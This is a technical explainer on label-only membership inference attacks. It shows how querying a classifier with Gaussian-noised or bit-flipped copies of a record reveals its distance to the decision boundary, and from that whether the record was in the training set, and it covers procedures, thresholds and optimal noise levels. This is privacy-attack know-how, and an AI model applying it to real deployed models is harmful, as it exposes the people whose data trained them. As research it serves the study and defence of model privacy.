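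Because the shift grows with the square of σ, halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compared flip rates measured on 10,000 noisy copies of each image with flip rates calculated from a flat approximation of the network around the image. On CIFAR-10, the two agreed best at low noise, and they agreed up to higher noise levels in networks trained to respond more smoothly to their inputs. But lower noise also leaves the attacker with fewer flips to count, so the noise level at which the formula is most accurate doesn't necessarily give the best attack.

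### Several neighboring classes

The formula assumes a single boundary, but a classifier with ten classes can have up to nine around an example. Suppose two flat, perpendicular boundaries each lie 0.23 from the example. At σ = 0.1, each alone would flip 1% of copies, and together they flip 1.99%, because a copy that crosses both counts only once. The formula turns this rate into a distance of 0.21. With nine perpendicular boundaries at the same distance, 8.6% of copies flip and the estimate falls to 0.14, although the nearest boundary is still 0.23 away.

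Han and colleagues give the exact flip rate for a linear classifier with any number of classes. It depends on the distance to each boundary and the angles between boundaries, which determine how often a noisy copy crosses two at once. In the networks they tested, the boundaries were far from perpendicular, so calculations like the one above are only illustrations. Copies cross both boundaries more often when the two face the same way, which distorts the distance estimate less, and hardly ever when they are on opposite sides of the example.

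With flat boundaries, extra classes can only lower the estimated distance, whereas curvature can raise or lower it. Neither error matters much to the attacker if it affects all examples alike, because a threshold tuned on a shadow model at the same σ corrects for it. The attack becomes less accurate when the errors differ between examples. An example with one close neighboring class may get a larger estimate than one that is slightly further from its nearest boundary but has close boundaries on several sides.

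### The certified radius

If no copy changes label, the formula gives an infinite distance. A more careful attacker can calculate how large a distance the observed labels support at a stated confidence. The certified radius that Li and Zhang measured, which comes from research on protecting classifiers against altered inputs, is nearly the same measure.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier from an existing one. For any input, the new classifier returns the label that the original model gives most often to noisy copies of that input. If the original model gives the most common label with probability *p*, then the noise-averaged classifier returns the same label for every input within a distance of

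$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

When the most common label is the true one, *p* is one minus the flip rate, so *R* equals the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

The proof needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives the label with probability *p* under noise centered on the example. They show that when the center of the noise moves, this probability falls most for a classifier whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the movement. After a movement of length *t*, that classifier still gives the label with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-t/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as *t* is smaller than *R*. Every other classifier gives the label with at least this probability, so the guarantee within *R* holds for all of them.

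The guarantee applies to the noise-averaged classifier, but the attacker is interested in the original one. For a linear classifier with two classes, the two are identical, and *R* is the true boundary distance. A network, however, can have a small region of another class very close to an example, and if few noisy copies land in that region, the average hides it. Li and Zhang's certified radii are therefore lower bounds on the distance to the noise-averaged classifier's boundary, but not necessarily on the distance to the network's own boundary.

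The attacker also has to estimate *p* from a finite number of copies. If *p* is the true probability, then *N* copies in a row keep their label with probability $p^N$. For 99.9% confidence, one can rule out only those values of *p* for which this would happen less than 0.1% of the time, so the lower limit on *p* is $0.001^{1/N}$. For *N* = 100 this is 0.933, and Φ⁻¹(0.933) is about 1.5. With 100 copies, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 1.5σ, even if the model gives the same label everywhere. More copies help only slowly:

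| Noisy copies, none flipped | Largest certified radius (99.9% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |

All examples with no flips get the same radius, so beyond this limit the attacker cannot tell a fairly distant example from a very distant one. The uncorrected formula has the same problem because it gives infinity for all of them. Its estimates also fluctuate when flips are rare. With a true flip rate of 1%, an attacker who submits 100 noisy copies sees no flips 37% of the time. With 10,000 copies, the count is usually between 90 and 110, which puts the estimated distance within about 2% of 0.23.

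### Noise that differs between features

The derivation assumes the same noise level in every feature. If feature *j* has its own noise level $\sigma_j$, and $u_j$ is the corresponding entry of the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, then the noise towards the boundary has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}.$$

When the noise variance differs across directions, an example's flip rate depends on the direction of the boundary as well as the distance to it. In a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary has the same direction for every example, so ranking examples by flip rate still ranks them by distance. In a network, two examples at the same distance can have different flip rates because the nearest parts of the boundary face different directions.

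As an extreme case, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the almost white pixels of each image, using a network trained on ImageNet, and adjusted its strength until 15% of copies changed label. Over 30,000 images, the length of this noise was mostly within a factor of two of $\sqrt m$ times the boundary distance. For some images with many white pixels, the network tolerated more noise than that. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are not random with respect to the boundary.

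Han and colleagues show that the flat-boundary result also holds for independent non-Gaussian noise when there are many features and no small group of them dominates the total movement towards the boundary. The central limit theorem then makes that movement approximately Gaussian. Their argument assumes that the noise averages to zero, which is not true of noise for yes-or-no features.

### Random flips of binary features

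Some records consist only of zeros and ones, such as a list of which products a customer bought. Gaussian noise would produce impossible values such as 0.93, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues flip each feature independently with probability *p*, which they tune on a shadow model.

Take a linear classifier with score $s=w\cdot x+b$. Flipping feature *j* changes it by $1-2x_j$, which is +1 if the feature was 0 and −1 if it was 1, so the score changes by $w_j(1-2x_j)$. A change of size *a* that happens with probability *p* has mean *pa* and variance $p(1-p)a^2$. Adding up all the features gives

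$$\text{mean shift}=p\sum_j w_j(1-2x_j),\qquad \text{variance}=p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2=p(1-p)\|w\|^2,$$

where the variance simplifies because $(1-2x_j)^2$ is always 1. The variance is the same for every record, and equals that of Gaussian noise with $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

The mean differs between records. Let *c* be the score that the classifier would give to a record with every feature equal to one half, so that $c=b+\tfrac12\sum_j w_j$. Substituting $w\cdot x=s-b$ turns the mean shift into $-2p(s-c)$, and the average score of the altered copies is

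$$(1-2p)\,s+2p\,c.$$

Random flips therefore spread the scores and also pull all of them towards *c*. At *p* = 0.5 the copies are completely random records and retain nothing of the original. For a record that the model correctly assigns to the positive class, the flip rate is approximately

$$r\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(1-2p)\,d+2p\,c/\|w\|}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right).$$

For a record in the negative class, the sign of *c* is reversed. The flip rate therefore depends on both *c* and the distance, and *c* makes records in one class look further from the boundary and records in the other look closer.

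The effect can be large. Suppose 330 of 600 features have a weight of 0.1, the other 270 have a weight of −0.1, and *b* is zero. Then *c* is 3 and the length of *w* is about 2.45. Two records with scores of 1 and −1 are both 0.41 from the boundary. With *p* = 0.05, the average score of the copies is 1.2 for the first record and −0.6 for the second. About 1.2% of the first record's copies flip, compared with about 13% of the second's. An attacker who applied the Gaussian formula with $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\approx0.22$ would estimate distances of 0.49 for the first record and 0.24 for the second.

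Within one class of this linear model, a lower flip rate still means a greater distance, so the attacker could correct the ranking with a separate threshold for each class. In a network, the weights that describe its local behavior vary from record to record, and so does *c*, so a threshold per class no longer removes the distortion.

Euclidean distance also means less for binary records. In the example above, a record with a score of 1 is 0.41 from the boundary, but the nearest boundary point has fractional features, so it is not a possible record. Each flip changes the score by only 0.1, so it takes ten well-chosen flips to bring the score to zero, a change with a Euclidean length of about 3.2. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) extends the certified radius to discrete inputs and measures it in the number of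 changed features.

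## Running the attack with fixed noise and with increasing noise

An attacker can turn label changes under noise into a membership score in two ways. With fixed noise, the attacker makes many copies of an example at one noise level σ and uses the number that keep the right label as the score. With increasing noise, the attacker raises σ step by step until the label changes and uses that level as the score. Both scores tend to be higher for examples further from the boundary, but the stopping level is very erratic unless the attacker submits many copies at each step.

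### Fixed noise

The attack takes an example *x*, its true label *y*, label-only access to the target model, a noise level σ, a query budget *N* and a threshold τ. It returns a score between 0 and 1 and a verdict of member or non-member.

1. Submit *x* itself. If the model returns a label other than *y*, give the example a score of 0 and go to step 5.
2. Make *N* copies of *x*. In each copy, add a fresh Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to every feature.
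3. Submit the copies and count those that the model labels *y*.
4. Divide the count by *N*. This is the score, and it equals one minus the flip rate.
5. Call the example a member if its score exceeds τ.

This is essentially the procedure of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, who use the model's accuracy on the copies directly as a proxy for distance. To set σ and τ, the attacker runs steps 1 to 4 on a shadow model for several values of σ and keeps the combination that classifies the most examples correctly. Tuning uses only the attacker's own model, so the target receives *N* + 1 queries per candidate. One shadow model may be enough, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that adding more made no significant difference to their label-only attacks on models trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

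Suppose one example lies 0.5 from a flat boundary and another lies 1.0 from it. At σ = 0.5, noise flips the predicted label for about 16% of the first example's copies and 2.3% of the second's. With 100 copies, the scores are about 0.84 and 0.98, with standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.015 across runs. A threshold of 0.92 would almost always separate the two.

### A histogram in place of confidence scores

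Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2021), in *Differential Privacy Defenses and Sampling Attacks for Membership Inference*, also use fixed noise, but they record every label the model returns, not just whether each one is correct. The attacker can then pass the histogram of labels to an attack designed for models that reveal their confidence scores.

The attack takes an example *x* without its true label, label-only access to the target, data for a shadow model, a list of noise levels and a number of copies *N*. It returns the share of copies assigned to each class and a membership score calculated from these shares.

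1. Train a shadow model.
2. For the shadow model's training examples and for held-out ones, submit *N* noisy copies at each noise level and record the share of copies with each label.
3. Treat the shares as confidence scores and run an ordinary score-based attack on them.
4. Keep the noise level at which this attack works best. Build the same histogram for *x* from the target's labels and apply the attack to it.

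Rahimian and colleagues submitted 100 copies per example. For images, they tried 21 noise levels, from 0 to 0.20 in steps of 0.01. Their score-based attack flags an example if the model's highest confidence exceeds a threshold. Here, that confidence is the height of the tallest bar in the histogram.

In the 2020 version of the paper, Rahimian and colleagues justify the histogram with a short derivation. They write the probability of a class at *x* as the average of its probabilities at noisy copies of *x*, weighted by how likely the noise is to produce each copy. An attacker can estimate this average by drawing *N* copies at random. When the model returns only labels, each copy's probability is either 1 or 0, so the estimate is the share of copies with that label.

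The histogram therefore estimates how often a noisy copy gets each label, which is not the same as the scores that the owner withheld. How close the two are depends on σ. For example, a logistic regression whose weight vector has length 5 has a confidence of 0.88 at a distance of 0.4 from the boundary. With σ = 0.34, 88% of noisy copies keep the label, which happens to match the confidence, but with σ = 1 only 66% do. The attack still works because, for a linear classifier with two classes, examples further from the boundary have a taller bar for the predicted label at any σ.

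This version doesn't need the true label, because the tallest bar can belong to any class. But an example the model confidently misclassifies also gets a high score, even though misclassification is evidence of non-membership. This may partly explain why the gap attack was more accurate than the histogram attack on the two datasets with the lowest test accuracy.

### Increasing noise

*LDL* (Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues, 2022) describes label-only attacks as adding noise of increasing magnitude until the model misclassifies the example, then using that magnitude to estimate its distance to the decision boundary. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes the Gaussian attack as adding noise continuously until the label changes, and allows it 700 queries per example in its comparison. Both papers cite Choquette-Choo and colleagues, whose noise attack instead measures accuracy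 at one tuned σ. Results for "the Gaussian noise attack" in different papers may therefore come from different procedures.

The increasing-noise attack takes an example *x*, its true label *y*, label-only access to the target model, a step size, a number of copies *n* per noise level, a maximum noise level and a threshold τ. It returns the noise level at which it stopped and a verdict on membership.

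1. Submit *x* itself. If the model returns a label other than *y*, record a stopping level of 0 and go to step 5.
2. Set σ to the lowest noise level, for example 0.1.
3. Make *n* fresh noisy copies at this level and submit them. If the model gives any of them a label other than *y*, record σ as the stopping level and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise raise σ by one step and repeat step 3. If σ is already at the maximum, record the maximum and go to step 5.
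5. Call the example a member if its stopping level exceeds τ.

The table covers the two earlier examples, at distances of 0.5 and 1.0 from a flat boundary, when the attacker submits one copy per noise level. For each example and level, it gives the chance that the copy flips and the chance that the procedure has stopped by then.

| Noise level σ | Copy flips, d = 0.5 | Stopped by now, d = 0.5 | Copy flips, d = 1.0 | Stopped by now, d = 1.0 |
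|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 10.6% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 28.8% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| 0.6 | 20.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.7 | 23.8% | 56.7% | 7.7% | 14.6% |
| 0.8 | 26.6% | 68.2% | 10.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.9 | 28.9% | 77.4% | 13.3% | 33.8% |
| 1.0 | 30.9% | 84.4% | 15.9% | 44.3% |
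| 1.2 | 33.8% | 93.0% | 20.2% | 63.7% |
| 1.5 | 36.9% | 98.2% | 25.2% | 83.9% |
| 2.0 | 40.1% | 99.8% | 30.9% | 97.1% |

For the closer example, the procedure stops at 0.4 or earlier in 15% of runs and goes beyond 1.0 in 16%, so the stopping levels of two runs can easily differ by a factor of two or more. If the attacker runs the procedure once on each example, the closer one has the higher stopping level 17% of the time, and the two tie 6% of the time.

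The attacker can reduce this randomness by submitting more copies per level, but that also lowers the stopping level, because a single flipped copy ends the procedure and more copies make a flip at a low σ more likely.

| Copies per level | Mean stopping level, d = 0.5 | Mean stopping level, d = 1.0 | Closer example stops later | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 17% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 2% | 6% |
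| 100 | 0.25 | 0.45 | under 0.1% | 2% |

Smaller steps have a similar effect, because the attacker submits more copies before reaching a given level. With one copy per level, halving the step to 0.05 lowers the mean stopping level of the closer example from 0.75 to 0.58. The bias is harmless if the attacker tunes the threshold on a shadow model with the same step and the same number of copies. A threshold tuned with one copy per level would be far too high for an attack that uses 100.

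With one copy per level, the procedure takes about 8 queries on average for the closer example and 12 for the other. Ten copies at a fixed σ of 0.5 take a similar number of queries and put the two examples in the wrong order only 4% of the time, though the examples tie in 21% of cases. Fixed noise does better because every copy is at a useful level, whereas with increasing noise the first queries are at levels where almost nothing flips. To use fixed noise, however, the attacker has to know a useful level in advance.

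### Searching for a set flip rate

A steadier way to use several noise levels is to find the σ at which a set share of the noisy copies, such as 10%, changes label. Franceschi and colleagues define robustness to noise in nearly this way, as the smallest scaling of the noise that changes the label with at least a given probability. If no scaling does, they set the robustness to infinity. Ford and colleagues used a share of 1% to compare the noise level with the distance to the decision boundary.

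At a flat boundary, 10% of copies flip when σ is *d*/1.28, so the two examples have levels of 0.39 and 0.78. Unlike the stopping level, this level is proportional to the distance and doesn't depend on the number of copies, although more copies make the estimate more precise.

The attacker can use repeated halving to find the noise level σ at which 10 of 100 noisy copies flip. Starting with a range from 0 to 2, the attacker submits 100 copies at σ = 1. If more than 10 flip, the level must be lower, so the search continues between 0 and 1. Otherwise it continues between 1 and 2. After seven rounds and 700 queries, the remaining range is less than 0.02 wide.

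The result is less precise than that, because the counts are random. When the true flip rate is 10%, the number of flips among 100 copies is usually between 7 and 13, which corresponds to an error of about 13% in σ. A target flip rate of 1% would need many more copies, since 100 copies would produce only one flip on average. The search also assumes that the flip rate rises steadily with σ. This holds for a correctly classified example at a flat boundary, but it may not hold for a network with curved boundaries and many classes.

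### Fresh noise or one scaled direction

In the procedures so far, the attacker draws new random numbers for every copy. As a shortcut, the attacker could draw one set of random numbers, *v*, and submit *x* + σ*v* for larger and larger σ until the label changes. These copies all lie on a straight line from *x*, so the result depends heavily on the direction of *v*.

Let *g* be the component of *v* that points straight towards a flat boundary. It is a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *g* is negative, as it is for half of all directions, the line leads away from the boundary and never crosses it. If *g* is positive, the line crosses at σ = *d*/*g*.

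Among the directions that cross the boundary, the median crossing level is 1.48*d*, and the middle 80% lie between 0.61*d* and 8*d*. The average is infinite because some directions run almost parallel to the boundary. If each copy gets fresh noise, an unlucky direction affects only that copy.

Scaling the noise becomes useful when the attacker draws many directions and reuses them at every level. Each copy flips at its own crossing level and, if the boundary is flat, stays flipped as σ grows. The share of flipped copies therefore never falls, so a binary search over σ gives consistent results. With 100 directions, the level at which 10 copies have flipped is the tenth-smallest crossing level. The smallest crossing level, by contrast, has the same downward bias as the stopping level in the increasing-noise procedure.

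Existing attacks look for the shortest distance to the decision boundary and need many queries to find it. *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* attributes this to this diversity of directions.

### Valid ranges and binary features

Pixel values usually have to lie between 0 and 1, and noise pushes some of them outside this range. The attacker can clip the noisy copies by replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. Clipping weakens the noise on very dark and very bright pixels. A completely white pixel can only get darker, by 0.4σ on average, and the standard deviation of the change falls from σ to 0.58σ. Images with large white areas therefore get weaker noise and become darker overall, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of other images. If the attacker clips the shadow model's copies in the same way, the threshold accounts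 for the average effect but not for differences between images.

Clipping also limits the useful range of σ. At σ = 2, it turns about 80% of medium-gray pixels completely black or white, and more noise hardly changes the copies. For images, the maximum σ in the increasing-noise procedure should therefore be well below 2. The two examples at distances of 0.5 and 1.0 assume features that aren't clipped, and even σ = 0.5 is very strong noise for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

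For records made of zeros and ones, the attacker raises the flip probability *p* instead of σ, up to 0.5. At low values of *p*, some copies are identical to the original. One dataset that Rahimian and colleagues used records which of 446 places a person has visited. At their lowest nonzero flip probability, 0.005, about 11% of copies are unchanged. The attacker already knows the label of these copies, so it can count them without submitting them.

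### Misclassified examples and the true label

Both procedures first submit the unaltered example and give it a score of zero if the model misclassifies it, following the definition of distance that Choquette-Choo and colleagues use. Without this check, a misclassified example could get a substantial score under fixed noise, because noise sometimes moves a copy into the correct class. With the check, the attack flags only correctly classified examples, as the gap attack does, and uses the noise to decide which of them to drop.

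Scoring all misclassified examples as zero discards the difference between narrow and confident errors. This only matters to an attacker willing to flag misclassified examples as members.

The check requires the true label. What Rajabi and colleagues call a weak attacker does not have it and uses the label that the model first returns instead. The steps are the same, but every example passes the check, so the attack loses the information that the gap attack relies on. A misclassified example far from the decision boundary then looks like a member.

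### Ties at the top

Under fixed noise, all examples with no flipped copies tie at the top score. For the class-mean classifier with 1,000 training examples, σ = 1 and 100 copies, about 56% of members and 18% of non-members tie this way. The strictest threshold that flags any examples therefore flags about 18% of non-members, so an attacker who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand non-members has no usable threshold.

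Picking at random among the tied examples reduces false alarms but finds proportionally fewer members. The attacker needs more copies or a higher σ to separate these examples. Increasing the noise avoids most ties because the procedure continues until a copy's predicted label flips or the noise reaches its maximum level.

### Setting a threshold without a shadow model

An attacker who lacks the data to train a shadow model needs another source of examples with known membership. Li and Zhang generate random images by drawing each pixel uniformly, and assume they were not in the training set. For each image, they search for the smallest change that alters the model's label, then set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the sizes of these changes.

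They tested this with 100 random images on the most overfitted network for each of their four datasets, using the HopSkipJump search rather than noise. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged examples that are members with the share of members that the attack finds. The score was high and nearly constant for thresholds anywhere between the top 30% and the top 80% of the random images' distances.

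In principle, the same recipe works with noise if the random images' scores replace their distances. But random pixels look nothing like photographs, so their percentiles are a poor guide to how many real non-members the attack would wrongly flag. The wide range of good thresholds may also be due to how strongly those networks overfit. On a model with a small gap between members and non-members, the choice of percentile would probably matter more.

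Real non-members are better for setting the threshold, and an attacker may have some, such as records created after the owner trained the model. Peng and colleagues suggest calibrating their single-query attack on a small set of non-members to reach a chosen false positive rate. With a noise score, the attacker would score known non-members and set the threshold so that, for example, it flags only 5% of them. This doesn't require any known members, but the attacker won't learn what share of members the attack will find.

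## Why too little or too much noise weakens the attack

If the noise is very weak, no noisy copy of any example changes label. If it is very strong, copies of every example change label at nearly the same rate. Members and non-members look alike in both cases. The attack works best when the noise level σ is comparable to the distances the attacker has to tell apart.

For the two earlier examples, at distances of 0.5 and 1.0 from a flat boundary, noise with σ = 0.1 flips about one in 3.5 million copies of the closer example and practically none of the other. An attacker who submits 100 copies of each therefore sees no flips. At σ = 10, 48% of the closer example's copies flip and 46% of the other's, because noise this strong puts a copy on either side of the boundary almost equally often from either starting point. Among 100 copies, chance alone typically changes the number of flips by about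 5, which hides the expected difference of 2.

The common rate is near one half only when there are two classes and a flat boundary. If a ten-class network assigned most very noisy images to one class, examples of that class would seem very far from the boundary and all others very close to it. The flip rate would then depend on an example's class and hardly at all on its distance.

### The best noise level for a single copy

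Suppose all members lie at distance *a* from a flat boundary and all non-members at a smaller distance *b*. The attacker submits one noisy copy and calls the example a member if the label is still right. This happens with probability Φ(*a*/σ) for a member and Φ(*b*/σ) for a non-member, so the attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) is

$$G(\sigma)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right).$$

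To find the best σ, one sets the derivative of *G* to zero. The derivative of Φ is the Gaussian density $\varphi(t)=e^{-t^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the condition is

$$a\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)=b\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right).$$

The left side measures how fast members lose their correct label as the noise grows, and the right side measures the same for non-members. Below the best level, extra noise hurts non-members more, which helps the attacker. Above it, members lose correct labels faster. Dividing the two sides gives $a/b=e^{(a^2-b^2)/(2\sigma^2)}$, and taking logarithms gives the best variance:

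$$\sigma^2=\frac{a^2-b^2}{2\ln(a/b)}.$$

For distances of 1.0 and 0.5, the best σ² is 0.75/1.386 ≈ 0.54, so σ is about 0.74. The advantage is 0.16 at that σ, compared with 0.006 at σ = 0.2 and 0.04 at σ = 5.

The formula is the logarithmic mean of $a^2$ and $b^2$, which always lies between them, so the best σ lies between the two distances. When the distances are close together, the best σ is nearly equal to both, and about 16% of copies flip. If all distances double, the best σ doubles too. It depends on the model and the scale of the features, so the attacker tunes it on a shadow model.

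### The best level when distances vary

In the class-mean classifier with 1,000 training examples, members lie at a mean distance of 2.66 and non-members at 1.50, and distances within each group have a standard deviation of 1. A copy keeps the correct label if the example's distance plus the noise perpendicular to the boundary is positive. Both are Gaussian and independent, so their variances add up to σ² + 1. The share of members' copies with the correct label is therefore $\Phi(2.66/\sqrt{\sigma^2+1})$, and for non-members 1.50 replaces 2.66. The best-variance formula still applies, but with σ² + 1 in place of σ²:

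$$\sigma^2+1=\frac{2.66^2-1.50^2}{2\ln(2.66/1.50)}\approx4.2,$$

which gives σ ≈ 1.8.

| Noise level σ | Members' copies with the correct label | Non-members' copies with the correct label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 93.4% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 99.1% | 91.1% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 97.0% | 85.6% | 0.11 |
| 1.8 | 90.2% | 76.7% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 68.3% | 0.12 |
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.9% | 0.04 |

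At σ = 0, the noisy copy is identical to the example, so the attack is the same as the gap attack. One noisy copy at σ = 1.8 also takes one query, but it more than doubles the attack's advantage and raises its accuracy from 53% to 57%. The peak is broad, and the attacker keeps at least about 85% of the best advantage anywhere between σ = 1 and σ = 3.

The σ that makes the attack strongest is a poor indicator of how much the model leaks. With 10,000 training examples, this σ is still about 1.7 because the typical distance to the decision boundary hardly changes, but the attack's best advantage falls from 0.13 to 0.02.

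An attacker who can submit only one copy sometimes does better with the clean example. If the formula gives a value below the variance of the distances, σ² would have to be negative, so the best choice is no noise. When the two groups are similar, this happens if the mean distance is smaller than the standard deviation, meaning the model is right less than about 84% of the time. Such a model already makes so many mistakes on unaltered examples that noise only weakens the signal. An attacker who can submit many copies still benefits from noise, because the model always returns the same label for the clean example.

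### How precisely many copies measure a distance

With *N* copies, the attacker can estimate the distance itself. The observed share of flips varies around the true flip rate *r* with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/N}$. The attacker converts it into a distance with $d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(r)$, which multiplies a small error in *r* by $\sigma/\varphi(d/\sigma)$. The standard deviation of the estimated distance is therefore approximately

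$$\frac{\sigma}{\varphi(d/\sigma)}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}.$$

Writing *z* for *d*/σ, so that *r* = Φ(−*z*), turns this into

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\Phi(z)\,\Phi(-z)}}{z\,\varphi(z)}.$$

The second fraction depends only on *z* and is smallest, about 1.28, at *z* ≈ 1.575. The best noise level is therefore σ = *d*/1.575 ≈ 0.63*d*. At that level about 6% of copies flip, and the error is about 1.28*d*/√*N*, or about 13% of the distance with 100 copies.

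For a single copy, the best noise level was close to *d*. With many copies, the fluctuation in the count also matters. Somewhat weaker noise then gives a better estimate, because it makes the counted events rarer, and counts of rare events fluctuate less.

The following table applies the formula to an example at distance 1.5 and a budget of 100 copies.

| Noise level σ | Expected flips among 100 copies | Typical error in the distance |
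|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00003 | no estimate |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | usually no estimate |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 44 | 1.26 |

At σ = 0.3 the attacker learns only that the example is not very close to the boundary. At σ = 10 the error in the estimated distance is almost as large as the distance. The formula is an approximation that needs at least a few flips, so the error it gives at σ = 0.75 is only a rough estimate.

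An attacker needs far more extra copies to compensate for too little noise than for too much. At σ = 10, matching the precision of 100 copies at the best level would take about 4,300 copies. At σ = 0.3, the first flip alone would take about 3.5 million copies on average. For the same precision, noise at twice the best level requires about 1.9 times as many copies, while noise at half the best level requires more than six times as many. With a flat boundary, an attacker who is unsure of the best level should therefore err toward more noise.

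### The same calculation in other fields

Statisticians face this problem when they plan experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a dose of a drug produces a response. In *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters*, Yang and Stufken (2009) consider models in which the probability of a response at dose *x* is $P(\alpha+\beta x)$, where *P* rises from 0 to 1 and α and β are unknown. In the probit model, *P* is Φ. The noise attack at a flat boundary is a probit experiment with dose 1/σ, α = 0 and β equal to the distance *d*. Each noisy copy is one trial, and it counts as a response if it keeps the label.

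The choice of dose affects the experiment's Fisher information, which measures how strongly the outcomes depend on the unknown quantity. The inverse of the Fisher information is the lowest variance that an unbiased estimate can have. One of the terms that Yang and Stufken use to build the information is

$$\frac{c^2\,P'(c)^2}{P(c)\,[1-P(c)]},\qquad c=\alpha+\beta x.$$

With α = 0 and *P* = Φ, this is the inverse square of the fraction in the error formula, so maximizing it again gives *c* ≈ 1.575. *D-Optimal Designs for Binary and Weighted Linear Regression Models* (Gündüz and Torsney, 2023) plots the square root of this term against its square root without the factor $c^2$. For the probit model, the plot is a closed curve that begins and ends at the origin, because the information vanishes as *c* goes to ±∞. In the attack, very weak noise makes *c* very large. Very strong noise brings *c*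 near zero, where the factor $c^2$ removes the information about the distance.

Researchers who test human perception call the best stimulus strengths "sweet points". In *Adaptive maximum-likelihood estimation of psychometric slope*, Lisi gives a variance formula for estimating how sharply a person's answers change with stimulus strength. If the person never answers carelessly, the variance is lowest at 1.575 standard deviations above and below their threshold. The attacker needs only one of these points, because the other corresponds to an example that the model misclassifies. Lisi also allows for a small chance that the person answers at random, which moves the sweet points closer to the threshold. If the target model sometimes returned a random label, the attacker would likewise want more noise, so that real flips outnumber the accidental ones.

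Too little noise causes a similar problem in signal processing. A sensor that reports only whether a reading exceeds a threshold gives one bit, like a classifier with two classes. *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values* (2018) analyzes a constant signal rounded to a limited set of values. When the noise is too small, the Fisher information vanishes over wide ranges of the signal, because every reading rounds to the same value. According to *Optimal Identical Binary Quantizer Design for Distributed Estimation* (2012), engineers often add noise before the threshold, which is called dithering, but this is usually necessary only if the existing noise is below a critical variance. An ordinary trained classifier has no noise of its own, so the attacker has to add all of it.

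### Limited queries and curved boundaries

The noise level σ matters because queries are limited and real boundaries curve. With a flat boundary and unlimited queries, the flip rate at any σ above zero would give the exact distance.

Only the first reason applies to the class-mean classifier, whose boundary is flat. An attacker who knew every distance exactly would be 72% accurate. The table gives the approximate accuracy with a finite number of copies and the best threshold for each σ.

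| Noise level σ | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 65% |
| 1 | 71% | 72% |
| 1.8 | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 70% | 72% |
| 10 | 64% | 72% |

With 10,000 copies, noise that was far too strong for a single copy does not weaken the attack. At σ = 0.3, however, 10,000 copies are still too few. The best threshold is a distance of 2.08, but noisy copies of examples more than about 1.2 from the boundary hardly ever change label, so the attacker cannot tell an example at 1.5 from one at 3.

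More queries do not remove the error from curvature, which shifts the estimated distance by about $\sigma^2K/2$, where *K* is the sum of the boundary's curvatures in the sideways directions. Suppose an example lies 1.5 from the boundary and *K* is 0.5. At σ = 0.95, the shift is about 0.23 however many copies the attacker submits. The random error is also about 0.23 with 100 copies, but it falls to 0.02 with 10,000, so nearly all the remaining error comes from the shift. At σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the shift is 0.06 and the random error 0.05. An attacker with more queries should therefore use less noise. With 100 copies, σ = 0.5 would usually fail, because more than 90% of the time no copy would flip.

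A tuned threshold corrects for any shift common to all examples, so curvature matters only when it differs between examples. If two examples are at distance 1.5, but one has *K* = 0.5 and the other has *K* = −0.5, their estimated distances differ by about 0.45 at σ = 0.95 but only 0.13 at σ = 0.5. In the class-mean classifier, the mean distances of members and non-members differ by 1.16, so a spurious difference of 0.45 would be serious.

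Strong curvature can even reverse the usual effect of noise. With the shift included, the flip rate is approximately

$$r\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac d\sigma-\frac{\sigma K}{2}\right).$$

If *K* is positive, the flip rate rises with σ up to $\sqrt{2d/K}$ and then falls. In the earlier example of a spherical boundary with a radius of 100, curving away from an example at distance 0.23, the flip rate peaks at σ ≈ 0.12, where only about 0.008% of copies flip. Stronger noise flips fewer copies because it moves them sideways past the region where the label would change. An attacker could not realistically submit enough copies to find out how close the boundary is.

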